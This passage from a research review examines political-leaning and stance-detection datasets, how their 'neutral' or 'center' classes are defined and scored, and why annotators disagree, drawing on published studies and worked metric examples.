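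The 1,080 exceptions could also have arisen without anyone judging the individual articles. AllSides rates some opinion pages and commentators separately from the outlets that publish them. A screenshot of the AllSides site in Baly and colleagues' paper shows an article on the right, calling for an end to Covid-19 lockdowns, under Marc Thiessen's name. Thiessen is a columnist at the *Washington Post*, which AllSides puts on the left. Mismatches could also arise if an outlet's rating changed but its articles kept the label that applied when AllSides listed them.

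Overlap between datasets is another reason for doubt. About half of the 7,722 articles in the Webis news bias 20 dataset also appear to be in Baly's. Both datasets took their labels from AllSides, but Volf and Simko describe Baly's labels as article-level and the Webis labels as outlet-level.

Even if the 3.11% figure came from independent judgments, it would apply only to articles that AllSides editors had picked to represent a side of a public debate. Outlets also publish articles on subjects such as hurricanes and shower cleaners. AllSides warns that an outlet rated Center may run individual articles biased to either side, and it offers a separate AI tool for estimating the bias of a single article.

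A 2019 SemEval contest on detecting extremely partisan news provides more direct evidence about outlet-level labels. It supplied 754,000 articles that were given their outlet's label and 1,273 that people had labelled individually, some of which the organizers kept for testing. According to Baly and colleagues, all the top teams got their best results without the articles labelled by outlet. The test articles were labelled individually, which favored training data of the same kind, but the outlet-level set didn't help even though it was hundreds of times larger.

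Ad Fontes scores would allow a fairer test than the 3.11% figure, because the company's analysts rate articles first and it derives outlet scores from those ratings. The test could count how many articles fall in a different class from their outlet.

### Twelve public datasets

Volf and Simko searched three online repositories and found 12 public datasets labelled for political leaning, all in English and about American politics. For the four largest, they used samples of 100,000 texts with equal class sizes, so the even shares in those rows result from the sampling.

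| Dataset | Type of text | Size | Left / center / right (%) | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGNEWS, balanced version | News | 100,000 (sample) | 33 / 33 / 33 | AllSides, by outlet |
| CommonCrawl news articles | News | 100,000 (sample) | 33 / 33 / 33 | AllSides, by outlet |
| Media political stance | News | 100,000 (sample) | 50 / 0 / 50 | AllSides, by outlet |
| Political tweets | Tweets | 100,000 (sample) | 50 / 0 / 50 | Author's party |
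| Article bias prediction (Baly and colleagues) | News | 37,550 | 35 / 29 / 37 | AllSides, described as by article |
| Qbias | News | 21,715 | 47 / 20 / 33 | AllSides, described as by article |
| Party platform topics | Statements | 11,557 | 53 / 0 / 47 | Party |
| Political podcasts | Episode descriptions | 11,047 | 48 / 0 / 52 | Podcast's known side |
| Webis news bias 20 | News | 7,722 | 47 / 16 / 37 | AllSides, by outlet |
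| Webis bias flipper 18 | News | 6,400 | 37 / 24 / 39 | AllSides, by outlet |
| GPT-4 political ideologies | Generated statements | 3,200 | 50 / 0 / 50 | GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 political bias | Generated statements | 612 | 30 / 29 / 41 | GPT-4 |

Volf and Simko count 37,550 articles in Baly's dataset, about 2,800 more than the original paper.

All seven news datasets take their labels from AllSides, so a systematic error in its ratings would affect all of them. Three of the datasets also overlap more than is apparent from the table. The two Webis sets share 5,132 texts, which is 80% of the smaller set, and both share texts with Baly's dataset. A classifier's results on these three datasets are therefore not fully independent.

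Five of the 12 datasets have no center class: the tweets, the party platforms, the podcasts, one news set and one of the GPT-4 sets. The party-based sets lack one because the United States has no large centrist party to supply texts. A classifier trained only on these five sets can only label texts left or right. The seven sets with a center class define it differently. Baly and colleagues reserve it for articles with a centrist position, whereas an Ad Fontes score near zero can also mean that an article presents both sides evenly.

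Labelling by outlet went most visibly wrong in the CommonCrawl set, which consists of news articles collected in bulk from the web. Volf and Simko expected nearly all of these articles to be political, but their politicalness classifier marked only 33% as political. They then read examples from the rest and confirmed that most weren't political. The true share is probably somewhat above a third, since the classifier misses political texts more often than it wrongly flags others. Even so, most of the articles had a left, center or right label that didn't describe their content.

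Volf and Simko kept the dataset because it was large and had a center class, but removed the texts that the classifier was very confident were non-political. BIGNEWS should contain a smaller share of non-political texts, because Liu and colleagues kept only articles about US politics from the start.

### Schemes for other countries

Left and right in these datasets mean roughly Democratic and Republican, which makes the labels hard to apply in other countries. *Read Between the Lines* (Lia, Dipta and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with labels for stance toward the government in news written in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. Its dataset, BanglaBias, has 200 articles on 46 controversial events between 2013 and 2025, such as disputed elections and student protests. Of these articles, 33 (16.5%) lean toward the government, 72 (36%) are neutral and 95 (47.5%) criticize it.

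Two native speakers independently labelled each article, considering whom it quoted, how it framed events and what opinions it stated openly. They disagreed on about 53 articles. A third annotator settled these after discussion and after considering the outlets' political affiliations. So even here, outlets influenced some labels where the text was least clear.

Labels based on an article's stance toward the government depend on who is in power. The Awami League governed Bangladesh until August 2024, when mass protests forced its leader out. An article defending the party would be pro-government before that date and might well be critical of the government afterwards, even with the same ideology. Lia and colleagues' labels therefore can't be converted into left and right, and neither can the comparison of ruling and opposition parties that Osman and colleagues used across 23 countries.

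Baly and colleagues mention a 2006 dataset that uses a different labeling scheme, based on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It contains 594 articles from bitterlemons.org, a website that published Israeli and Palestinian views of the same issues. Each article is labeled Israeli or Palestinian according to the author's side of the conflict, so an Israeli socialist and an Israeli nationalist would get the same label. Two editors and about 200 guest authors wrote the articles, so a classifier is less likely to succeed by recognizing a few writing styles, but the dataset is too small for training modern classifiers from scratch.

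### Is one dimension enough?

Many political scientists would object to placing texts on a single left-right scale. When a text is left on economics and right on culture, a single label either leaves out one position or averages the two, and the average may be "center", which describes neither position.

The panel that reviewed the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages found support for free markets and the conservative establishment, and opposition to populism. AllSides suggests that readers further to the right may see such views as centrist or even left-leaning. If so, the survey's Lean Left result partly reflects a split within the right, which a left-to-right scale can't show. AllSides acknowledges this limitation and lists 14 types of ideological bias that its scale doesn't capture.

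Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political questionnaires to 26 language models to test how well the questionnaires' scales match. The economic scales agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. The Political Compass's "social" scale had almost no correlation (0.03) with another questionnaire's scale for authority versus liberty, although both are supposed to measure attitudes to authority. The social scale correlated much better with a scale for cultural progressivism. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that evaluations with a single axis are insufficient. The numbers may not hold for newspaper articles, since the respondents were language models, but the result is a reason to distrust any scale that combines economics, culture and authority.

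The usual reason for keeping a single left-right scale is cost. Haroon and colleagues point out that checking whether a platform such as YouTube steers people toward radical content requires a way to label huge numbers of videos. Volf and Simko, who use the single scale despite its limits, note that labelling by hand quickly becomes expensive as the amount of text grows. Extra scales would multiply the cost. Having three analysts rate Baly's 34,737 articles would take about 104,000 judgments on one scale and about 417,000 on four. Even Sakhawat and colleagues used a single seven-point scale, from far left to far right, for the news articles in their study. They took outlet-level labels from the website Ground News and treated them only as a proxy.

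Cost is a good reason not to label each article on several scales, but it matters much less when articles take their labels from their outlets. BIGNEWS needed only 11 outlet ratings for its millions of articles, and four scales would have raised that to 44. The main obstacle for outlet-labelled datasets is that AllSides and Ad Fontes each publish a single left-to-right score.

A better defense of the single scale is that American politics is unusually one-dimensional. In recent decades, one dimension has been enough to predict most votes in Congress, so reducing a party platform or a senator's speech to left or right loses little information, though it loses much more for a libertarian magazine or a populist podcast. For such texts, Volf and Simko suggest adding a "mixed" class or scoring agreement with each side separately.

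## What the third label means and how it is scored

A dataset with three labels needs a place for every text that doesn't clearly belong to either side. Dataset makers call this third class "neither", "none", "neutral" or "center", and it can hold at least five kinds of text. An annotator labelling stance toward Dana Reyes, the invented Senate candidate, might see these posts:

- "Reyes is right about schools and wrong about taxes" is balanced.
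- "Both parties should give ground: raise the minimum wage, but only by a dollar" takes a centrist position.
- "Reyes speaks at the library at seven" expresses no opinion.
- "Can anyone recommend a plumber?" is off-topic.
- "Oh great, Reyes again" is unclear, because it could be sincere or sarcastic.

None of these posts clearly supports or opposes Reyes, but they have little else in common. A campaign looking for undecided voters needs the balanced post, not the one about the plumber. If two datasets each label 25% of their texts "neutral", those texts may be mostly posts by undecided people in one dataset and mostly spam in the other.

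### What stance datasets put in the third class

The "neither" class of SemEval-2016 can include all five, although workers found no clue to the stance in nearly all its tweets. Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) present 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year in *Mawqif-XT*. Their "None" label covers irrelevant tweets as well as tweets with no evidence of support or opposition. However, they removed off-topic tweets by hand before labelling, so the class should consist mostly of tweets about the target that take no side.

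"Neutral" is a broader label in TruthStance, the Truth Social dataset. Ameen and colleagues use it for replies that are irrelevant, vague, purely expressive or promotional, and for replies to a post that makes no clear claim. Even an enthusiastic "Yes!!" to such a post is therefore labelled neutral.

Most "neutral" examples in VAST are off-topic because a program created them by pairing comments with random topics. Allaway and McKeown had the program reject any topic that shared a word with the comment's existing topics. This check misses topics that are related in meaning but share no words. A comment calling for higher taxes on the rich could be labelled neutral toward "inequality", although most readers would infer a stance.

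Models probably recognize off-topic pairs more easily than texts that discuss the target without taking a side, and recent results fit this. Li and colleagues gave five models essentially the same definition of "neutral" for VAST and for the Chinese conversations of ZS-CSD. On VAST, all five had a higher F1 score for neutral than for either side. GPT-5.6 scored 82 on neutral, 78 on "against" and 74 on "for". On ZS-CSD, it scored only 59 on neutral, compared with 79 on "against" and 83 on "for", and 620 of its 655 errors involved the neutral class. The datasets also differ in language and format, so the makeup of the neutral class may not be the only cause of the difference in neutral scores.

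The label an unclear text gets depends on the instructions. SemEval-2016 workers had to pick the most likely option, and Ameen and colleagues told annotators to choose the label that best fits a comment's overall intent. Under either rule, "Oh great, Reyes again" would probably count as "against". Li and colleagues told their models to label a text neutral if it was too ambiguous. A model that followed this instruction could lose points on a dataset whose annotators had guessed.

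For news, the third label often depends on how an article uses quotations. The instructions in *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) define a neutral article as one that keeps an objective tone and balances quotations from supporters and critics. An article that has a calm tone but quotes only critics partly meets both this definition and the one for "oppositional". *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) uses "neutral" for messages that report an event without taking sides or that quote opposing views. Such a message can be labeled neutral even if its channel openly supports one side, which would not be possible if labels were assigned to whole outlets.

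### "Center" as a position and as an absence

Baly and colleagues define their center class as articles biased toward a centrist ideology. They exclude articles without political bias, such as those about sports and technology. By this definition, the minimum-wage post is center and the library post does not belong in the dataset.

AllSides, which supplied the labels, defines "center" differently. In *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019), it describes a Center outlet as one that doesn't predictably publish content tilted left or right. Such an outlet may show little bias or be equally biased toward both sides. If most of Baly's labels come from outlet ratings, as seems likely, his center class probably contains many plain reports that don't argue for any position, centrist or otherwise.

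Ad Fontes Media is more explicit about the mixture. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why content can land in the middle of the company's scale: it argues for a centrist position, balances opposing positions, reports facts with minimal bias, or isn't political. A debate between the far left and the far right can therefore get the same score as a weather report. The company avoids calling the category "neutral" because it believes all content has some bias. Its article *What Does it Mean if a Source has a ‘Middle/Balanced’ Bias?* gives the example of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid that publishes many unsubstantiated celebrity rumors. Most of the tabloid's articles score at or near zero because they aren't about politics.

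The table compares these definitions. A dash means that the definition doesn't mention such texts.

| Scheme | Third label | Balanced | Centrist position | No opinion | Off-topic | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | Neither | Yes, under 1% | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VAST | Neutral | – | – | A few | Most of the class | – |
| Will-They-Won't-They | Comment | – | – | Yes | No, separate label | – |
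| TruthStance | Neutral | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes, if vague |
| Mawqif-XT | None | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Baly's articles | Center | – | Yes | No | No | – |
| Ad Fontes ratings | Middle or Balanced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

### How a mismatch becomes an error

A model can follow its instructions exactly and still lose points if the gold labels use a different definition. Haroon and colleagues asked language models to classify titles as liberal, neutral or conservative, and told them to label titles with no ideological content as neutral. They then scored the answers against three sets of labels, one of them from AllSides.

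This instruction is almost the reverse of Baly's definition. The instruction makes a headline such as "Senate passes budget bill" neutral because it lacks ideological content, while Baly and colleagues keep texts out of their center class for that same reason. An opinion piece in favor of centrist policies does have ideological content, so the instruction provides no label for it.

Suppose a test set has 100 titles from each class, and 40 of the left-wing titles and 40 of the right-wing ones are plain headlines like the one about the budget. Their gold labels are "left" and "right" because of the outlets that published them. A model that follows the instruction will call all 80 neutral. Even if it gets every other title right, its accuracy will be 220/300, or 0.73, and its precision for "neutral" will be 100/180, or 0.56. In the confusion matrix, the model will appear to overuse "neutral",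 although it read every title correctly.

Something like this seems to have happened with real titles. GPT-4o labelled a video called "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically" neutral, then changed its answer to liberal when Haroon and colleagues revealed that it came from CNN. A Fox News video about the yule log tradition went from neutral to conservative in the same way. On the articles with AllSides labels, GPT-4o matched 88% of the labels when given only the outlet's name and 50% when given only the title. Many of the mismatches on titles alone probably arose because the title didn't contain the information that the label records.

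Putting the dataset's own definition in the prompt removes part of the problem. The definition would specify how to label a centrist opinion piece, for example. It can't help with a plain headline labelled "left", because no definition based on the text would produce that label.

### Cutting a scale into three

When a dataset starts from numerical scores, the neutral label depends on the cut-offs. Haroon and colleagues cut both the Ad Fontes scale and the YouTube scale into equal thirds, which is simple, but the cut-offs don't correspond to any change in the texts. They write that they borrowed the cut-offs of −14 and +14 from Ad Fontes, but the company's "Middle or Balanced" category runs only from −6 to +6. An article at −10 is therefore neutral in the dataset, although Ad Fontes places it left of the middle.

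Any cutoff can separate nearly identical texts. Imagine two articles that differ in one word: one calls a governor's budget "cruel" and the other calls it "harsh". Three analysts rate both on the Ad Fontes scale. The first analyst gives both articles −12, and the second gives both −14. The third gives the "cruel" version −17 and the "harsh" version −15. If an article's score is the average of the three ratings, the "cruel" version scores −14.3 and is classed as liberal, while the "harsh" version scores −13.7 and is classed as neutral. A two-point difference in one analyst's rating, on a scale that spans 84 points, has changed the class.

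The "harsh" article has the same label as an article scored +13.7, more than 27 points away. A classifier that gives the two budget articles the same label, as it probably should, will get one of them wrong. Comparing predicted scores with the original scores would avoid this, because a prediction of −14 would be almost right for both.

The same thing can happen to entire outlets. AllSides rates Reuters at −0.8, so in a three-class dataset that copies outlet ratings, a shift of 0.2 would move every Reuters article from center to left.

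Two of the twelve datasets that Volf and Simko collected start with five classes instead of a score, dividing each side into moderate and extreme. Volf and Simko merged the two levels on each side, so a mildly left-leaning text counts as left, whereas it would count as neutral under the Ad Fontes cuts at −14 and +14. A classifier trained on the merged labels would therefore lose points on the Ad Fontes articles because its neutral range is narrower, even if it ranked every article correctly from left to right.

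Folding also hides how serious a mistake is. Labeling a moderate-left text extreme left no longer counts as an error, and labeling it center counts just as much as labeling an extreme-left text center.

### The SemEval score

The SemEval-2016 score is the average of the F1 scores on the "for" and "against" classes. The third class, "neither", affects it only through mistakes, such as labelling a tweet that takes no side as "for". Mohammad and colleagues borrowed this idea from information retrieval, the field behind search engines, where irrelevant documents vastly outnumber relevant ones. Very few tweets in a random sample show a stance on any given target, so a useless program that always answered "neither" would have high accuracy, but its SemEval score would be zero.

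The SemEval score penalizes a classifier much less for ignoring the third class when that class is small. Suppose 40 of 100 tweets are for the target, 40 are against it and 20 take no side. Classifier A never predicts "none". It labels the 80 opinionated tweets correctly and splits the other 20 evenly between the two sides. Each side then has a precision of 40/50 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The SemEval score is the average of these two F1 scores, so it is also 0.89. Macro-F1 includes the zero for "none", so it is only 0.59.

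Classifier B also makes 20 mistakes, but of the opposite kind. It correctly answers "none" for all 20 tweets that take no side, but also gives that answer for 10 tweets on each side.

| | Accuracy | SemEval score | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, never answers "none" | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Classifier B, answers "none" too often | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

A scores slightly higher than B on the SemEval metric but much lower on macro-F1. Which is better depends on the use. A is a poor choice for counting supporters and opponents, because it assigns a side to every tweet. If 80 of the 100 tweets took no side and the rest were evenly divided, A would still count 50 supporters and 50 opponents, when the true numbers would be 10 and 10. Its SemEval score would then fall to 0.33, which would reveal the problem.

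About 18% of the SemEval-2016 test tweets are labelled "neither", close to the share in the example. The organizers' most-common-label baseline never predicted "neither" and scored 65.22. Its macro-F1 over all three classes would have been 43.5.

The choice of measure can change which dataset looks harder. GPT-5.6 had a macro-F1 of 78 on VAST and 74 on ZS-CSD in the tests by Li and colleagues. Applying the SemEval formula to the same results gives 76 on VAST and 81 on ZS-CSD.

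A possible defense of the SemEval score is that people have trouble agreeing on the third class, and Mawqif-XT gives unusually direct evidence that they do. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 62.95% of them, leaving 369 with some disagreement. Albalawi and colleagues found that 244 of these (66.12%) were disagreements between "None" and one of the two sides. Yet "None" is the final label of only about 13% of the tweets. If disagreements had arisen at random, in proportion to how common each label is, somewhat more than a third would have involved "None". The annotators mostly disagreed about whether a tweet showed a stance at all, and much less often about which side it was on. They had the same difficulty with sentiment, where 67.76% of disagreements involved "Neutral".

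Albalawi and colleagues use the SemEval measure for their dataset, so a classifier gets no separate score for "None", the class that caused most of the annotation problems. Those problems still affect the results. When annotators are split between "None" and "Favor", the final label determines whether a prediction of "Favor" is correct, which affects precision or recall for "Favor".

### Translating one set of labels into another

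Researchers who combine datasets have to decide which third classes match, and many just rename them. In *B-CARE*, Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) tested models on four stance datasets and renamed the "neutral" label in one, about Covid-19, to "none" to match two of the others. They kept two labels for the fourth, P-Stance, which has no third class. Renaming is harmless if the classes hold the same kinds of text, but it hides any difference between them.

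In *Cross-Domain Label-Adaptive Stance Detection* (2021), Hardalov, Arora and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to do better. They gathered 16 datasets with about 50 labels in all, counting each dataset's labels separately. For each dataset, they trained a model on the other 15 and had it label texts from the one left out. The model could output only the labels of those 15, so they needed a way to translate its answers into the labels of the left-out dataset.

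They first sorted all the labels by hand into five groups: positive, negative, discuss, other and neutral. The labels for the two sides were easy to match, but the third classes were harder, and labels with the same name didn't always belong together. They put "comment" in "discuss" for Will-They-Won't-They, which has a separate label for unrelated tweets, but in "other" for a dataset about rumors, where it covers 72% of the tweets. They put VAST's "neutral" label in "neutral", although most of those examples are mismatched pairs that resemble the "unrelated" texts in "other".

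A model trained directly on the five groups had an average macro-F1 of 32.78, lower than the 35.19 for random guessing. Hardalov and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's tendency to predict the "discuss" group and to the variety of the datasets.

They then let the model keep the original labels and translated each answer into the label with the most similar name in the new dataset. They measured similarity with word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers. The best embeddings gave an average score of 42.67 and the worst gave 32.22. Matching by name alone can mislead. In VAST, for example, "con" wasn't the closest match for any label the model predicted, so the model could never mark a comment as opposed to its topic.

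The best method, with an average of 49.20, combined names and groups. It looked for a matching label in the same hand-made group and, if there was none, moved on to the most closely related group. It used the same predictions as the translation by name, so the choice of translation alone raised the average from 32 to 49. The best result was still far below the 65.55 that the model reached when it had training data from every dataset.

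If a dataset has only two labels, a third has to be derived. *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023) describes a way to do this for x-stance, a Swiss dataset labelled only "for" and "against". A classifier trained on x-stance gives each statement a probability of being "for", and statements whose probability is within one standard deviation count as neutral. The range depends on the other statements about the same target, so a mildly supportive sentence could be neutral among strongly worded ones and "for" among bland ones.

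### Proposals for a fourth label

Removing some kinds of text from the third class can make it clearer. Volf and Simko mention a possible "mixed" class for texts that support both sides. They filter out non-political texts with their politicalness check instead of adding a label for them. The filter works with any leaning dataset, but a strict one discards some political texts and a lenient one lets non-political texts through.

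Another option is to label relevance and stance separately. The prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) has a model record whether a text discusses a policy issue and whether it supports the issue, opposes it or is neutral. This distinguishes off-topic texts from texts that discuss the issue without taking a position, but balanced and ambiguous texts still share the neutral label with texts that express no opinion.

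Scoring each side separately would distinguish these too. In B-CARE, a language model rates the evidence for every possible label from 0 (none) to 3 (strong and direct) without choosing between them. Sabbaghan and Caragea use the ratings to find predictions that are likely to be wrong, but the format would also suit labelling. The post that praises Reyes on schools and criticizes her on taxes might score 2 on both "for" and "against", while the post about the library would score 0 on both.

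A "mixed" class would probably be more useful for long news articles than for tweets, because articles have more room to support each side on a different issue. Tweets that weigh both sides are so rare in SemEval-2016 that the class would contain at most about a dozen of the 1,249 test tweets. A single tweet would change recall for the class by about 8 percentage points, and macro-F1 would give the class as much weight as "against", which has over 700 tweets. A separate label for off-topic texts is worth having for both articles and tweets, since such texts are common in unfiltered data and annotators can usually recognize them.

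## Why annotators disagree

The amount of disagreement a paper reports depends partly on how researchers calculate it. Suppose three people label 100 posts as for, against or neither. They all agree on 60 posts and split two to one on the other 40. Full agreement is 60%. The share of pairs of annotators who agree is 73%, because one pair in three still agrees on a split post. The average share of annotators who chose the majority label is 87%. If the three labels were equally common, Cohen's kappa would be 0.60. All four figures describe the same labels, so a percentage from one paper can't be compared with a kappa from another, or even with a percentage calculated differently.

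### Agreement in published datasets

SemEval-2016 reached 81.85% on the most generous of these measures, the average share of annotators who chose the majority label. For Will-They-Won't-They, a dataset about company mergers, Conforti and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.67 between pairs of their finance experts. Another expert then labelled 3,000 of the tweets and agreed with the gold labels at a kappa of 0.88. Conforti and colleagues compare the 0.88 with agreement percentages of 63.7% to 79.7% for crowdsourced datasets. Kappa can't exceed the percentage agreement it is calculated from, so the expert must have matched at least 88% of the gold labels. But 0.67 is the fairer figure to compare with agreement among crowd workers.

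The kappa of 0.88 is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. When Conforti and colleagues scored the expert's labels as they would a classifier's, the macro-F1 on the four healthcare mergers averaged only 74.7. The accuracies they list for each class imply that the expert matched about 80% of the gold labels, which would give a kappa near 0.7.

For BioStance, the Reddit dataset on bioethics, Huang and colleagues give both Krippendorff's alpha and a percentage.

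| Target | Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human clinical trials | 0.96 | 95.15 |
| Organ transplants | 0.85 | 93.73 |
| Gene editing | 0.83 | 91.17 |
| Abortion | 0.79 | 92.63 |
| Euthanasia | 0.76 | 87.50 |
| Mandatory vaccination | 0.74 | 86.71 |
| Average | 0.82 | 91.33 |

Annotators agree more on gene editing than on abortion as measured by alpha, but less as measured by percentage. Huang and colleagues suggest that people state their views more clearly on scientific and procedural topics than on moral ones. However, the reported alpha for clinical trials may be too high, since the label counts imply a value of about 0.91 if the percentages are shares of agreeing pairs.

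Other datasets have lower alphas. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) collected eight judgments on each of 2,050 statements from news articles. Crowd workers decided whether each statement agreed that global warming is a serious concern, disagreed or was neutral. Alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 over five rounds of labelling, and most disagreements were between "neutral" and one of the other two labels.

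Agreement on political leaning can be even lower. Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, showed workers two Reddit posts about the same politician, organization or place, one by a left-leaning user and one by a right-leaning user, and asked which author was more likely to be on a given side. Alpha was 0.39 on 630 pairs. With two possible answers, this means two workers agreed about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed.

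### Missing context

Some texts don't contain enough information to determine their stance. Luo and colleagues' annotators split across all three labels on the sentence "The global warming debate is over." An activist might mean that the science is settled, while a skeptic might mean that the scare has passed.

*ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) measured how much context changes the labels. Crowd workers read 562 tweets from the 2016 campaign and judged whether each tweet's author supported Trump or Clinton. At least three workers labelled each tweet in each of six conditions: the tweet alone, or the tweet with part of the author's profile, the full profile, the author's two previous tweets, the author's two previous political tweets, or the author's party registration.

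On average, 84% of workers chose the majority label when they saw only the tweet, and 88% did when they also saw either the political tweets or the party. Yet the majority label was the same across all six conditions for only 43% of the tweets.

Higher agreement didn't always mean better labels. Joseph and colleagues studied the accounts of 318 other users in detail to establish whom they supported, then tested classifiers trained on the labels from each condition on these users. The labels made with party registration gave an average F1 of 0.68 across the two sides. Those made with two previous tweets of any kind gave 0.71, although the workers had agreed less (84%). Workers who knew the party often assigned a side to people who had shown none. A check of 90 disputed tweets suggested that these workers had paid too little attention to the text, and that some of their agreement came from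 relying on party registration instead.

### Indirect evidence and sarcasm

Annotators often infer a stance on one target from a stance on another. For example, a tweet in favor of masks suggests that its author also favors vaccines. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) allowed such inferences when annotators labelled tweets about Trump, masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Annotators also recorded their confidence, and were to choose "very confident" only when the stance was explicit.

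When both annotators were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet, and agreement (alpha) was still between 0.7 and 0.9 when only one was. Neither was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, where alpha fell to 0.40. Labeling these tweets involved various kinds of guesswork, including inferring a stance on one target from a stance on another, so the 0.40 doesn't measure how unreliable those inferences are on their own.

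Huang and colleagues examined the BioStance items with low agreement and named irony, sarcasm and exaggeration as major causes, but published no counts. Sarcasm may distort a text's label more than missing context does, because a reader who misses the sarcasm will probably choose the opposite side. When workers in the ConStance experiment saw only a tweet by a Trump supporter and labeled it wrongly, they tended to choose "neutral".

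### The wording of the task

Annotators can understand a text equally well and still disagree about how it relates to the target. Zhang (2026), in *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree*, calls this the projection problem. For example, the writer of a text may accept climate science but oppose carbon taxes. If the target is "climate change", an annotator who gives more weight to the science may label the text "for", while one who gives more weight to the taxes may label it "against".

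The target "lockdowns" was unclear to annotators in the 2021 study by Joseph and colleagues because it didn't specify whether complaining about a consequence counts as opposing the policy. Homeschooling came up in 6.4% of the lockdown tweets, mostly in posts by exhausted parents, many of whom supported lockdowns as a health measure. A narrower target, such as "closing schools to slow the virus", would leave less room for interpretation. Even with the very specific target in Will-They-Won't-They, experts often disagreed about whether a tweet said that a merger would happen or merely commented on the deal.

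### The annotator's politics

Annotators with different political views can label the same text differently, but the measured effects are often small. Among Luo and colleagues' 398 workers, Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as the others to say that a statement treated global warming as a serious concern. If 40% of the others chose that label, about 42% of Republicans would. Luo and colleagues had expected Republicans to choose it more often, because a skeptic may be quicker to see a sentence as exaggerating the threat.

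In the Reddit study by Shen and Rosé, workers with the same politics agreed with each other only slightly more than workers in general did, or even less. Agreement (alpha) was 0.43 among left-leaning workers, 0.37 among right-leaning workers and 0.33 among those in the center. But the majority answers of left-leaning and right-leaning workers differed more often than those of any other pair of groups. One reason was that workers were reluctant to attribute abusive posts to their own side. For instance, right-leaning workers were less likely than left-leaning ones to think that a post calling Joe Biden a pedophile came from the right.

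Annotators' party affiliation can affect their answers to some questions and not others. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), a study of a related task, Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled comments about Covid-19 vaccination. Party had a significant effect on how they classified a comment's subject, but not on whether they thought it described a vaccinated person or expressed regret. Even on the subject, agreement between Democrats and Republicans (kappa 0.51) was as high as between other groups.

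The divide was clearer in *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), where annotators judged whether comments on LGBTQ+ news were positive or negative toward LGBTQ+ people. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group did with Republicans. Models trained separately on each group's labels showed the same pattern.

### Party names in the text

The party named in a text can also influence annotators. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten people 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the center-right People's Party, the far-right Freedom Party or no party. For example, they sometimes inserted "Greens" or another party's name after "We" in the statement "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

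Attributing a statement to the Greens made coders 22 percentage points more likely to label it "positive", mostly instead of "neutral". The names of the two center parties had no detectable effect. The Freedom Party's name made "negative" labels more likely, according to the coefficients reprinted in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers 2024), although the original study's abstract appears to describe this effect the wrong way round. Coders seemed to rely on the party mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

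Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with four language models, including GPT-4o. In the statistical model used for the human coders, the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 46 percentage points. Without adjusting for differences between statements, the increase was 14 points. The center parties' names also affected the language models' labels, though they had not affected the human coders'.

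*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in judgments of whole news articles. Sentiment toward Barack Obama or Joe Biden shifted the perceived leaning to the left, and sentiment toward Donald Trump shifted it to the right. Both shifts appeared in judgments by human experts and by GPT and Llama models.

Dataset makers can remove names so that annotators judge the statement instead of the party's reputation, but this makes some texts impossible to interpret.

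### Comparing tweets with survey answers

Annotators who agree have read a text the same way, but they could all be wrong about its author's views. Joseph and colleagues tested this in the 2021 study by comparing the labels on people's tweets with those people's survey answers. The respondents had taken part in online surveys in the United States between April 2020 and February 2021 and had volunteered their Twitter handles.

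The final sample contained 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people. For each target, Joseph and colleagues selected similar numbers of people whose survey answers were for, against and neutral. Two of five researchers labelled each tweet, and a third settled disagreements. The comparison with the surveys excluded tweets on which either annotator was "not at all" confident.

Leaving aside people with neutral survey answers, labels in favor of Trump or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns matched the surveys more than 90% of the time. But about 30% of the people labelled as favoring masks or vaccines had given survey answers against them, and about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump said they had voted or would vote for him.

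The annotators also identified almost none of the people with neutral survey answers. That result depends partly on a broad definition of neutral, which included people who said they were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated.

The 30% figure would probably be lower in an ordinary sample of users. In the survey, 66% of respondents favored masks and 15% opposed them, but the researchers sampled the two groups about equally. If annotators misread the same share of mask opponents in a sample with the survey's proportions, only about 9% of the "pro-mask" labels would be wrong.

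Changes of mind explain some of the mismatch. Most of the mask surveys took place in May and June 2020, and most of the mask tweets came later. Someone who rejected vaccines in an early survey might have tweeted happily about getting one the next year, and any annotator would reasonably label that tweet pro-vaccine. But two surveys of the same person matched more often than a survey and a tweet did, even over similar gaps in time. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people may also express different opinions on Twitter than in a survey, and the mismatches did consistently make users look more liberal.

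A high kappa is therefore evidence that other annotators would produce similar labels, but not that the labels match what authors believe. This distinction matters little for testing whether a model labels tweets as people do, but much more for replacing an opinion poll with a stance classifier.

### Dropping and outvoting disagreement

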